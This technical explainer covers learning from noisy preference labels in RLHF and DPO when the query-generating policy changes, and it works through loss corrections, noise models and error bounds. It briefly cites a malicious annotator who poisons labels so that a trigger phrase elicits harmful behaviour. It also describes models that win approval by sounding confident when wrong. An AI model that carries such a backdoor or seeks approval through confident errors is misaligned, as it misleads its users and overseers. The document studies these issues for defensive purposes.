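# Learning from noisy preference labels while the policy that generates the queries changes

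## What happens when preference labels are noisy and the policy keeps changing?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as a helpful answer or a backflip by a simulated robot. In the most common version, an annotator compares two outputs and picks the better one. The pair is called a preference query, and the recorded choice is a preference label. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible output in each situation.

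Some preference labels are wrong because annotators get tired, misread things or sometimes guess. Some statistical methods provably tolerate wrong labels, but most of the proofs assume that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. RLHF often breaks this assumption because the policy generates the outputs that annotators compare, and each batch of labels changes the policy that generates the next batch of outputs. How much of the theory still applies depends on what kinds of errors annotators make, what changes between batches, and which guarantee one wants.

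### One round of the loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the same loop to text. With text, a round starts when the current policy receives a prompt x, say an article to summarise, and writes two outputs, A and B. An annotator reads both and picks one. (Ziegler and colleagues actually showed four at a time, to spread the cost of reading the prompt.)

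The developers then fit a reward model, a network that scores outputs, to all the labels so far. For this they need an assumption that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

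Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward output a 73% chance, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). This loss is close to zero when the reward model already scores the winner far above the loser. When the model scores the loser higher, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap, so a mistaken label on an obvious pair affects the model more than a mistaken label on a close one. The loss depends only on reward differences, so adding the same amount to the reward of every output for a prompt doesn't change it. Labels can therefore determine rewards only up to such a shift.

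Next comes the policy. The developers adjust it to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is an output that the policy π writes. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty matters because the reward model is only trustworthy near the outputs it learned from. Then the updated policy writes new pairs and the round starts again. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times over the course of a run, each time on every label collected so far. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes online RLHF in the same way: the dataset at iteration t holds pairs from every policy up to that point.

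Earlier labels can also affect the choice of queries more directly. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on earlier labels and sent annotators the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Queries that depend on earlier labels, directly or indirectly, are called adaptive. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) surveys a growing set of methods for choosing them.

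Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the labels at the start, which keeps the distribution fixed. On the game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. The labels in that test came from a program that knew the true score, so annotator error was not the cause. The reward model had not been trained on the situations that the later policy reached. Ziegler and colleagues found that, for summaries of posts from the TL;DR dataset, people preferred the policy trained with continuing label collection over the one trained on a fixed set 71% of the time. On two tasks that only asked for a certain style, people were about evenly split. How much a fixed distribution hurts the policy therefore varies a lot with the task, and developers of large language models have mostly been willing to collect fresh pairs. *General Exploratory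 Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models among the systems trained in rounds like these. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3 went through several rounds in which a pretrained reward model, rather than a person, labelled the pairs.

Many developers now leave out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution. For a given reward r, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving that for the reward gives

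r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

−log σ(β log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises its loss by ordinary supervised training, with no reward model to fit and no reinforcement learning. In the original version, the pairs come from the reference policy and stay fixed. Later versions run DPO in rounds on pairs from the updated policy, as *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes, so changes in the policy again change its training data. DPO also keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, which can fail even when every label is accurate. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no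 set of rewards fits these preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies how far a failure of this assumption limits DPO.

### Close preferences and mistakes

Suppose A and B are nearly equal and the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring A is 0.55. An annotator who picks B has not made a mistake. The model expects 45 picks in 100 to go that way, and the 55–45 split is exactly the information from which the reward difference can be recovered. An annotator who meant to pick A and clicked on B has made a mistake. The flip rate, ε, is the probability of the latter: that a recorded label is the reverse of the preference it should record. If p is the true probability of preferring A, then the share of recorded labels in favour of A is

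(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Label errors move every preference probability towards one half. With ε = 0.05, the better response is labelled as preferred at most about 95% of the time, even when it is far better. A reward model fitted as if there were no errors would therefore estimate a reward difference of at most about 3, however large the true difference is.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for label noise by assuming that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time, which flips 5% of labels, since a random answer is right half the time. They reasoned that people still make some errors even when the comparison is obvious. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they did not explain the 10% figure, and estimates the rate from data instead.

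The two sources of randomness are easy to separate in simulation. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) wrote a simulated annotator with a rationality constant that controls how random close choices are and a separate flip rate for accidents. They varied one setting at a time on robot walking and manipulation tasks. Two leading algorithms did fairly well with correct labels but often did badly with either kind of randomness. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses both kinds and explains that randomness on close pairs is unbiased, while accidental flips affect easy and hard pairs alike and produce labels that no reward function can account for. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses this design, applying five of B-Pref's imperfections to every query at once.

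With real annotators, the error rate is unknown. If 68% of labels on a pair favour A, annotators might prefer A with probability 0.68 and make no errors, or prefer it with probability 0.80 and have 20% of their labels flipped. More labels on the same pair won't distinguish these cases. Ziegler and colleagues noted that their queries had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the outputs were similar, which was common because they came from the same policy. When the researchers labelled four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers less often, 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Some of that difference is probably due to error, but we can't tell how much from the agreement rates.

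Estimates for public datasets are open to the same doubt. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program for finding probable labelling errors, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Pan and colleagues treat these figures as estimates of the noise rate, which seems too strong for the two highest. Two-way labels with a 50% flip rate would carry no information, so the 48% more plausibly includes many close preferences and mistakes by the checking model as well as labelling errors.

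Noise models also differ in how the error rate varies across pairs. Constant noise has the same flip rate on every pair, as in the 10% accident setting in *B-Pref*. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) analyses a slightly looser version for binary classification, in which the flip rate can depend on the correct answer. An annotator who favours the output on the left would produce this kind of noise.

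Pair-dependent noise has a flip rate that varies with the two outputs. In a simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026), the annotator sees the true reward difference plus a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.5. A pair whose rewards differ by 0.1 then gets the wrong label about 42% of the time, and a pair 1.0 apart about 2% of the time. The simulation treats the higher-reward output as the correct choice, so randomness on close pairs counts as error. Under Bradley-Terry, most of that randomness would count as signal, so flip rates from different papers are often not comparable. Pair-dependent errors can also occur on pairs whose rewards are not close. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes language models that sound confident when they are wrong and win approval for it. An annotator may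 mislabel a pair containing such an output every time, and training on approval makes outputs like that more common.

With adversarial noise, someone chooses which labels to flip. The analyst assumes no probability distribution over the flips, only an upper limit C on their number, called the corruption budget. Casper and colleagues give the example of a malicious annotator who prefers harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. With 10,000 labels and C = 100, at most 1% of the labels are wrong, but all 100 wrong labels can be on one rare topic and outnumber the correct ones there.

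### Three changes that look alike

Between two rounds of labeling, the pairs shown to annotators, the annotators' error rate, and people's actual preferences can all change. These different changes can look the same in the data.

Suppose annotators compare pairs of summaries. On clear pairs, 90% of people prefer the same summary, and on close pairs 60% do. In round 1, two thirds of the pairs are clear and the annotators make no mistakes, so 80% of labels match the majority's preference. By round 5, only 70% do. Any one of three changes could produce exactly this drop. The policy may have improved and its summaries become more alike, so that only a third of the pairs are now clear. The mix of pairs may be the same, but the annotators are in a hurry and flip one label in six. Or the pairs may be the same and the annotators careful, but people have grown used to polished summaries, so pairs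 that used to split 90–10 now split 75–25.

When only the mix of pairs changes, and the labelling probability for any given pair stays the same, the change is called covariate shift. Policy drift, the change in the distribution of queried outputs during training, routinely causes it. The old labels remain valid, though they may concern outputs the policy no longer produces. If annotators are making more errors, the remedy is to correct for the errors or find better annotators. If their tastes have changed, the old labels accurately record preferences they no longer hold, and it may be best to drop those labels. Relabelling the round 1 pairs would help somewhat in identifying the cause, because under pure covariate shift the labels would split as before. But it would not distinguish hurried annotators from annotators whose tastes have changed, and it would miss errors that only the new outputs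 provoke.

When noise depends on the pair, the overall flip rate can also change without any change in the annotators. Suppose annotators always flip 20% of labels on close pairs and none on clear ones. If close pairs go from a third of the queries to two thirds, the overall flip rate doubles from about 7% to 13%. A method that still relies on a single flip rate estimated in round 1 would then underestimate the noise.

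### What a guarantee might promise

Ordinary guarantees for noisy labels rely on a fixed distribution, which makes the training examples representative of the cases the model will later face, and on independence, which lets errors average out. Natarajan and colleagues, for example, assume that each label flips independently and that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

A toy case shows how a changing policy can make a labeling error permanent. Suppose detailed answers are better than terse ones and every annotator can see this, but each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. A system collects three labels comparing the two styles, then writes only in the style that won the majority. With probability 2.8%, at least two of the three labels are flipped, and the system writes terse answers permanently because no later query contains a detailed one. If the queries had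 come from a fixed distribution, the next thousand labels would have corrected the error. Real policies change less abruptly, and the KL penalty and random sampling keep some probability on both styles, but the mechanism is the same. Past labels affect which pairs are compared next, even though annotators may still flip each new label independently.

Theorems in this area also give quite different guarantees. The weakest is that a corrected loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the random label flips equals the loss on clean labels. Natarajan and colleagues construct such a loss. Unbiasedness alone does not limit how far the loss on a finite sample may be from that average.

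A stronger guarantee is that the reward model is accurate on the queried pairs. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove this for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features, with labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model and contain no flips. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated weights is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n) after n comparisons. But this error is measured on the queried pairs, so a mistake about a feature counts only as much as the two outputs in the queries differed on that feature. If no query contrasted a polite answer with a rude one, the estimated weight on politeness can be anything and the bound still holds.

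Developers ultimately want a good policy, but a reward model that is accurate on the queried pairs is not enough to produce one. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four possible outputs in which a policy that picks the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it learns from. On the same problem, a policy that lowers the estimated reward of rarely compared outputs has a loss that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The difference comes from coverage, which is how well the collected pairs represent the outputs used to judge the reward model or policy. For a system in use while it learns, the corresponding measure is regret, the total reward lost over time compared with always choosing the best output.

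Even good coverage would not be enough. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly, if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to write. How far apart the scores are depends on which policy wrote the outputs, so a reward model's usefulness for training can change as the policy changes, even if its accuracy stays perfect.

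## Do corrections for flipped labels still work when queries depend on past labels?

Corrections for flipped labels still work if developers know the flip rate and only want a reward model that is accurate on the pairs annotators compared. Earlier labels may influence which pair comes next, but they don't make an annotator more likely to misread it, so a correction that is right on average remains so. The correction fails when the flip rate changes and developers keep using the old rate. No correction provides information about outputs that nobody compared.

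### Undoing the flips on average

Suppose that annotators reverse a share ε of labels, with ε below one half, and that developers know ε. They want a loss that they can compute from the recorded label and whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the correct label. Write L(A) for the ordinary loss when the label favours A, L(B) for the loss when it favours B, and L̃ for the loss they are looking for. If A is the correct label, developers see A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. If B is correct, these probabilities swap. So L̃ has to satisfy two equations:

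(1 − ε)·L̃(A) + ε·L̃(B) = L(A)

(1 − ε)·L̃(B) + ε·L̃(A) = L(B)

Natarajan and colleagues found their corrected loss by solving these equations, in a version that allows a different flip rate for each correct answer. With a single flip rate, the solution is

L̃ = [(1 − ε)·L(observed label) − ε·L(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε).

To check it, suppose A is correct. The average of L̃ over the flips is then

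[(1 − ε)²·L(A) − ε(1 − ε)·L(B) + ε(1 − ε)·L(B) − ε²·L(A)] / (1 − 2ε).

The L(B) terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so only L(A) remains. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) put the DPO loss into this formula and called the result robust DPO. The same formula works for a separate reward model.

For the Bradley-Terry loss there is a simpler way to write it. Let m be the reward difference between the labelled winner and the labelled loser, so that the ordinary loss is −log σ(m). Reversing the label adds exactly m to this loss, and the corrected loss becomes

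−log σ(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]·m.

With ε = 0.1, the correction adds a pull of 0.125 in the direction of each label, whether the label is right or wrong. Right labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so most of these pulls point the right way, and on average they exactly offset the confidence lost to the flips.

If many annotators label the same pair and a share q of them favour A, the corrected loss is lowest when the model's probability of preferring A is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), the inverse of the flip-rate formula. This value can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If 19 of 20 labels favour A and ε = 0.1, it is 1.06, so the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows and has no minimum. Preference datasets often have just one label per pair, so q is 0 or 1 and every pair has this problem. The rewards stay finite because different pairs share the same model parameters and developers limit how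 large these parameters can get. Chowdhury and colleagues assume such a limit in their analysis.

### Label smoothing pulls the other way

Before robust DPO there was conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023. It uses the same two losses but adds them:

(1 − ε)·L(observed label) + ε·L(reversed label).

This is label smoothing, a general technique for stopping a classifier from becoming too sure of its training labels. It looks like a correction for flips, but it moves the fitted probability further towards one half. Suppose that people prefer A with probability 0.8 and that annotators flip 30% of labels, so that 62% of recorded labels favour A. With plenty of labels, the possible losses give these results:

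| Loss | Value for one label | Fitted probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L(observed) | 0.62 |
| Conservative | (1 − ε)·L(observed) + ε·L(reversed) | 0.55 |
| Corrected | [(1 − ε)·L(observed) − ε·L(reversed)]/(1 − 2ε) | 0.80 |
| Likelihood | −log[(1 − ε)·σ(m) + ε·σ(−m)] | 0.80 |

Conservative DPO in effect applies the flips a second time. It can still be useful on small datasets, because the best fit to a single label is a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1, so training puts less pressure on the model to memorise a wrong label. It also ranks the better output higher as long as ε is below one half, but it doesn't recover the size of the preference.

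The likelihood loss in the last row builds the flips into the model's prediction and then fits that prediction to the labels. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers in this way. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is a biased estimate of the loss on clean labels. Its value is biased, but with enough data its minimum is in the right place, which is what matters for training. The loss also limits the influence of a single wrong label on an obvious pair, because one label can add at most −log ε, or 2.3 when ε = 0.1. However, the loss is no longer convex in m, and an optimiser can get stuck where the model is confidently wrong.

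### What the correction costs

An unbiased loss can still be a very noisy one. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the resulting error for log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of d features of an output determines its probability. With n comparisons, the error in the learned weights is at most of order

(1/(1 − 2ε))·√(d/n),

multiplied by a constant that depends on β, the price of moving away from the reference policy, and on how large the reward differences can get. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) has a simple origin. Drop the denominator of the corrected loss, which doesn't change where the minimum is. The random part of the gradient then stays about as large as it was with clean labels, but the loss is flatter by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so the same random push moves the minimum further.

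Because the error bound shrinks as 1/√n, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows by the square of this factor, 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is 1.56 times as many labels as with clean data for ε = 0.1, 6.25 times as many for ε = 0.3 and 25 times as many for ε = 0.4. These are ratios between upper bounds, so the actual increase may differ.

The bound assumes that developers know ε, that ε is the same for every pair, and that all the pairs come from one fixed policy, the model as it was before preference training. To show that accurate weights lead to a good policy, Chowdhury and colleagues also assume coverage, meaning that the starting policy's outputs vary in every direction of the feature space. The bound on lost reward then includes a factor √κ, where κ is large if the outputs of the policies under consideration vary much more in some direction than the starting policy's outputs did.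 For neural network policies there is an extra error term that more data doesn't remove, so the result is in effect a guarantee for log-linear policies.

The experiment accompanying the theory was small even for 2024. GPT-2-large, a language model from 2019, completed the openings of IMDb film reviews, and an automatic sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, trained on 10,000 of them and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, reached 0.83. With a separate reward model, label smoothing did better than no correction, reaching 0.87 compared with 0.78, but the robust correction was still best at 0.94. The experimenters chose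 the flip rate themselves and never changed the source of the pairs, so these results only confirm that the correction works when its assumptions hold.

Chowdhury and colleagues did not know the flip rate in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, so they tried four values for the assumed rate, ε, and got the best results with ε = 0.1. Pan and colleagues' checking program flagged far more of the labels in the same collection, 39%, but the ε that gives the best training results is not an estimate of how often annotators erred.

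Training without any correction can work well for some purposes, even at high flip rates. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse how often models trained for a limited number of steps with ordinary DPO or two related losses pick the wrong output on new, correctly labelled pairs. Their theorem covers a stylised case in which the model chooses between two one-token answers and its internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error rate stays near zero until ε gets close to one half. This is because symmetric flips weaken a preference without reversing it, and picking the better output requires only the preference's direction.

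The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² also appears here. When the clusters are loose, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(c²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors, where c measures how concentrated the clusters are. Halving c multiplies this lower bound by four, as does raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3, and doing both multiplies it by sixteen. When Im and Li fine-tuned Llama models on statements about an AI's attitudes, training tolerated more flipped labels for the attitude whose two classes were further apart in the model's representations. They leave training with continuing feedback as an open question. In that setting, c could change between rounds because the separation depends on the model as well as the data.

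### When earlier labels choose the next pair

Let H be everything that has happened by the time an annotator sees the pair at step t, including all earlier pairs and labels, the policies trained on them, and the choice of the current pair. If the annotator flips the label with probability ε whatever H contains, the two equations above apply to this label on its own, and the expected corrected loss given H equals the expected clean loss given H. The calculation does not require the pair to come from a fixed distribution.

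For a fixed reward model, let D be the corrected loss minus the clean loss on a label. The running total of D over all labels so far is a martingale, which is a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its current value. A gambler's winnings from betting on fair coin tosses are the usual example. Even if she doubles her stake after every loss, her expected gain on the next toss is still zero. Choosing a pair in preference learning is like choosing a stake, because the reward difference on the pair determines how much a flip changes the loss, but past labels can't be used to predict whether a flip will happen.

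Martingales with bounded steps obey much the same limits as sums of independent errors. If the reward difference is never more than M in either direction, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of D over n labels is within

(M/(1 − 2ε))·√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

of zero. With M = 4, ε = 0.1 and 10,000 labels, the average corrected loss is within 0.07 of the average clean loss 95% of the time, however the pairs were chosen.

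Natarajan and colleagues use the same step in an appendix on online learning. Their learner updates its weights after every noisy label, and the corrected gradient is unbiased given all the labels before it. They show that its total loss on the correct labels exceeds that of the best fixed set of weights by at most a multiple of √n on average. Their theorem assumes a sequence of examples fixed in advance, so the labels affect the learner but not the queries. Most of the proof carries over to adaptive queries, but the last line fails because the best weights in hindsight then depend on which queries came up, and therefore on the flips. The bound still holds for any weights chosen in advance.

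A reward model fitted to the data has a similar problem, since it too depends on the flips. Chowdhury and colleagues deal with this by treating the whole list of pairs as given and the labels as independent. This isn't valid when queries depend on past labels, because later pairs then contain information about earlier flips. For example, if rounds 2 to 5 contain only detailed answers, the labels in round 1 probably favoured detail.

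A self-normalised bound gets around the problem. For each query, let u be the difference between the two outputs' feature vectors, and let e be the random part of the label's effect on the gradient, which has mean zero given H and size at most 1. Add up the matrices u·uᵀ over all n queries, plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix, and call the result V. This matrix records how much the compared outputs have differed in each direction of feature space. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every n at once,

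‖Σ e·u‖ ≤ √(d·log(1 + nS²/(λd)) + 2·log(1/δ)),

where S is the largest length that u can have and the norm on the left uses the inverse of V, so that it allows more total error in directions with more data. The name refers to this scaling, because V comes from the same adaptively chosen pairs as the sum. The inequality is a standard tool in the theory of linear bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only a noisy reward for it.

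If this inequality replaces the step in Chowdhury and colleagues' proof that assumes independent samples, the rest of the argument for log-linear policies or linear rewards still holds. The average error on the queried pairs is then of order √(d·log n/n)/(1 − 2ε). Adaptivity makes this bound larger than the original by a factor of about √(log n), which is 3 for 10,000 labels.

The corrections rely heavily on the assumption that flips depend only on the current pair. Suppose developers ask for a second opinion whenever a label disagrees with the reward model, and keep the second label. Each annotator may still err 10% of the time, but the flip rate among the kept labels is no longer 10% and now depends on the reward model. An adversary who picks which labels to flip after seeing the queries also breaks the assumption, and that case needs a different kind of analysis.

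### From accurate labels to a good policy

Chowdhury and colleagues' proof uses independence a second time, to show that the collected pairs vary about as much in each direction as the starting policy's outputs do. Nothing replaces this step when the policy keeps changing. Like Zhu and colleagues' bound, the self-normalised bound does not limit the error in directions the queries did not cover.

In a set of 10,000 queries, the two answers might always differ by one unit of detail but differ by one unit of politeness in only 25 cases. If the two differences are uncorrelated, the uncertainty about the weight on detail is proportional to 1/√10,000, or 0.01, and the uncertainty about the weight on politeness to 1/√25, or 0.2. The reward model can be very accurate on the queried pairs even though its weight on politeness is 20 times less certain than its weight on detail. If the policy then starts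 to vary its politeness, its rewards will depend on the less certain weight.

The earlier toy case is an extreme example of this: two flips out of three labels made a system write terse answers forever. Correcting the loss wouldn't have prevented that. The corrected loss is unbiased for each label, but three labels are too few for the errors to average out, and the system never asks about detail again. This is consistent with a martingale bound, which is very loose after three labels and doesn't tighten in a direction that queries have stopped exploring.

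Computing V requires only the pairs, not their labels, so developers can measure coverage directly instead of deriving it from an assumption about the sampling policy. With linear rewards, they can also see which features need more comparisons. For a neural network, whose features change during training, V is at best a rough guide. Training itself tends to make coverage worse. As a policy settles on one style, two outputs for the same prompt become more alike, u gets shorter, and each new labeled pair adds less to V. Giving old pairs more weight can help only in directions that at least one old pair covers.

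### An outdated flip rate

A changing flip rate does more damage than adaptive queries. Return to the pair on which people prefer A with probability 0.8, and suppose developers measured a flip rate of 0.1 in round 1. By round 5 the annotators are in a hurry and flip 30% of labels, so the recorded share in favour of A is

0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62.

Correcting with the old rate gives (0.62 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.65, and correcting with the true rate gives (0.62 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.8. The true reward difference is 1.39. The outdated correction gives 0.62, which is less than half of that and barely better than the 0.49 obtained with no correction.

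More labels don't fix this, because with the old rate the error D no longer has mean zero. The sum of these errors was a martingale, but it now has a steady drift that grows in proportion to n, while its random part grows with √n. For a reward model that puts the better output ahead by m, each label adds an average error of 0.25m. Over 10,000 such labels, the drift reaches 2,500m, while the random flips contribute only about 57m.

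Overestimating the flip rate can be worse than underestimating it. If the true rate is 0.1, 74% of labels favour A. Developers who assume a rate of 0.3 would then compute a corrected probability of (0.74 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1.1. No reward difference can produce a probability above 1, so the loss pushes A's reward upwards without limit. It therefore seems safer to guess too low than too high.

Natarajan and colleagues misstated the flip rates by between 0.1 and 0.4 on six standard classification datasets, and in most cases accuracy hardly changed. This is consistent with the example because a classifier only has to decide whether a probability is above or below one half. When both labels have the same flip rate, a misstated rate below one half doesn't change that decision. A reward model also has to compare how large the probabilities are. Suppose that a plain style beats a baseline with probability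 0.7 in round 1, and a new, better style beats the same baseline with probability 0.8 in round 5. If the round 1 flip rate is used to correct both rounds, the estimated reward advantage is 0.85 for the plain style and 0.62 for the new one. The reward model correctly estimates that both styles beat the baseline but ranks them the wrong way round, so the next policy update will favour the plain style.

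If developers know the flip rate in each round, they can make the conditional average right again by correcting each label with the rate that applied when the annotator gave it. Finding the rate is harder. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest cross-validation, trying several rates and keeping the one that works best on held-out data, but cross-validation on data from old rounds tends to select the old rate. Developers could get a current estimate by inserting pairs with known answers into each batch. With 200 such pairs and a true rate of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.03. But this estimate only covers pairs that are clear enough to have known answers, and annotators may make more errors on the rest.

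*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) applies Natarajan and colleagues' correction while the policy generates its own training data. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has a model write several answers to a question and rewards each according to how it compares with the group. The noisy labels are a reward model's judgments of whether mathematics and programming answers are right. Before training, El Mansouri and colleagues use examples with known solutions to estimate how often wrong answers pass and how often right answers fail, and they keep these two error rates fixed throughout training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correction raised the accuracy of a small Llama model from 52.5% to 59.2% with one reward model and from 64.0% to 68.5% with another.

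Some of these gains may come from an effectively weaker KL penalty. The variant behind these figures subtracts the group average from each answer's reward. When the error rates are the same for all questions, this subtraction cancels everything in the correction except multiplication by a constant, about 1.7 for the first of the two reward models. Multiplying all rewards by 1.7 has much the same effect as cutting the KL penalty by 41%. A weaker penalty would also explain why the corrected Llama model reached 68.5% with simulated error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, but only 65.7% with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation.

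The assumption of fixed error rates is also doubtful for this kind of noise. A reward model usually scores the same answer the same way every time, so its errors don't average out as an annotator's random mistakes do. If some type of wrong answer always passes, training makes that type more common, and the rate of false passes rises above the initial estimate. El Mansouri and colleagues leave error rates that change over time to future work.

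### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Under pair-dependent noise, policy drift alone can make a single flip rate outdated. A correction with a separate rate for each pair would avoid this. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose one called flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO. It predicts each pair's flip rate from the average length of the two responses, their average log-probability under the policy, their average implicit reward (the reward that DPO reads off the policy's probabilities), and the difference between the two responses on each of these. A logistic regression turns the features into a flip rate ε(pair), which goes into the likelihood loss from the table above:

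−log[(1 − ε(pair))·p + ε(pair)·(1 − p)],

where p is the policy's implied probability that the recorded winner is better. A label with an estimated flip rate of 0.5 has no effect on training. Above 0.5, the method trains towards the opposite of the label. Xu and colleagues first let the policy learn a little from the raw labels, then fit the flip model, and then alternate between the two.

Labels on a single pair can't separate preferences from flips, as with the earlier pair on which 68% of labels favoured A. Because FA-DPO allows flip rates above one half, that figure could also come from a preference of 0.2 with 80% flips. FA-DPO can separate these explanations only because it restricts what flips may depend on. If the flip rate follows a simple curve in length, it can be detected from pairs whose quality has little to do with length. The difference in implicit reward is much less informative,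 because the Bradley-Terry model already predicts divided labels on close pairs, and a flip model based on closeness can explain the same division.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with correct flip rates, the method's loss has the same minimum as the ordinary loss on clean labels. They also prove that, with a correct preference model and sufficiently varied features, gradient descent finds the flip model's parameters quickly. Each proof assumes that the other half of the method is already right, so neither shows that alternating between the two from a poor start will succeed. In an ablation at a 20% flip rate, the policy picked the better response on 77% to 85% of test pairs without the warm-up that sets the starting point, and on 97% to 99% with it.

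In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to a randomly chosen rule based on features of the pair. On the UltraFeedback dataset with 40% of labels flipped, a one-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO picked the better response 71% of the time, compared with 52% for ordinary DPO and 48% for robust DPO. Robust DPO, which corrects for flips using the wrong noise model, therefore did slightly worse than no correction. The test suits FA-DPO unusually well because the rule flips every pair whose score exceeds a threshold and leaves the others alone. This concentrates the wrong labels in one region, where a method that assumes a single flip rate below one half can't reverse them. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but these were among the features that determined the flips.

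The same experiments limit how far one can take Im and Li's reassuring result. Im and Li remark that their theorem should also hold when each label has its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of ε. On HH_Golden, ordinary DPO picked the better response 99% of the time with no added flips, but only 59% of the time when Xu and colleagues' rule flipped 40% of the labels. Random flips at that rate should have done far less damage, because the good and bad responses in this dataset are very distinct. The most likely explanation is that the average rate can replace ε only if the flip rate is unrelated to the pair's content.

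A changing policy raises further problems for FA-DPO, which Xu and colleagues tested only on fixed datasets. Two of its three kinds of feature depend on the current policy's probabilities, so the estimated flip rate of an old label changes whenever the policy does, even though the annotator's chance of a mistake was fixed when they read the pair. Developers could store the feature values from that time or use only features of the text. They could then reuse the flip model in later rounds, provided that annotators still treat a given pair the same way and that new outputs resemble old ones on the features that cause mistakes. Casper and colleagues' example of confident but wrong answers would probably violate the second condition. Neither length nor probability shows whether an answer is wrong, so a flip model that fits the early rounds well could miss annotators' mistakes that become more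 common as training continues.

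## What does active learning theory guarantee when labels are noisy?

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples people label. Some methods find nearly the best classifier available under any kind of label noise, often with far fewer labels than random selection needs. Noise reduces this advantage, and if only the overall noise rate is known, active learning cuts the number of labels by at most a constant factor. The theorems still hold when each query depends on earlier labels, but they assume that the queries come from a fixed source, which isn't true when the policy generating them is being trained.

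Most active learning theory is about binary classifiers. A reward model becomes a binary classifier if we consider only which of two outputs it scores higher. Its error rate is then the share of recorded labels it fails to predict.

### Why informative examples can mislead

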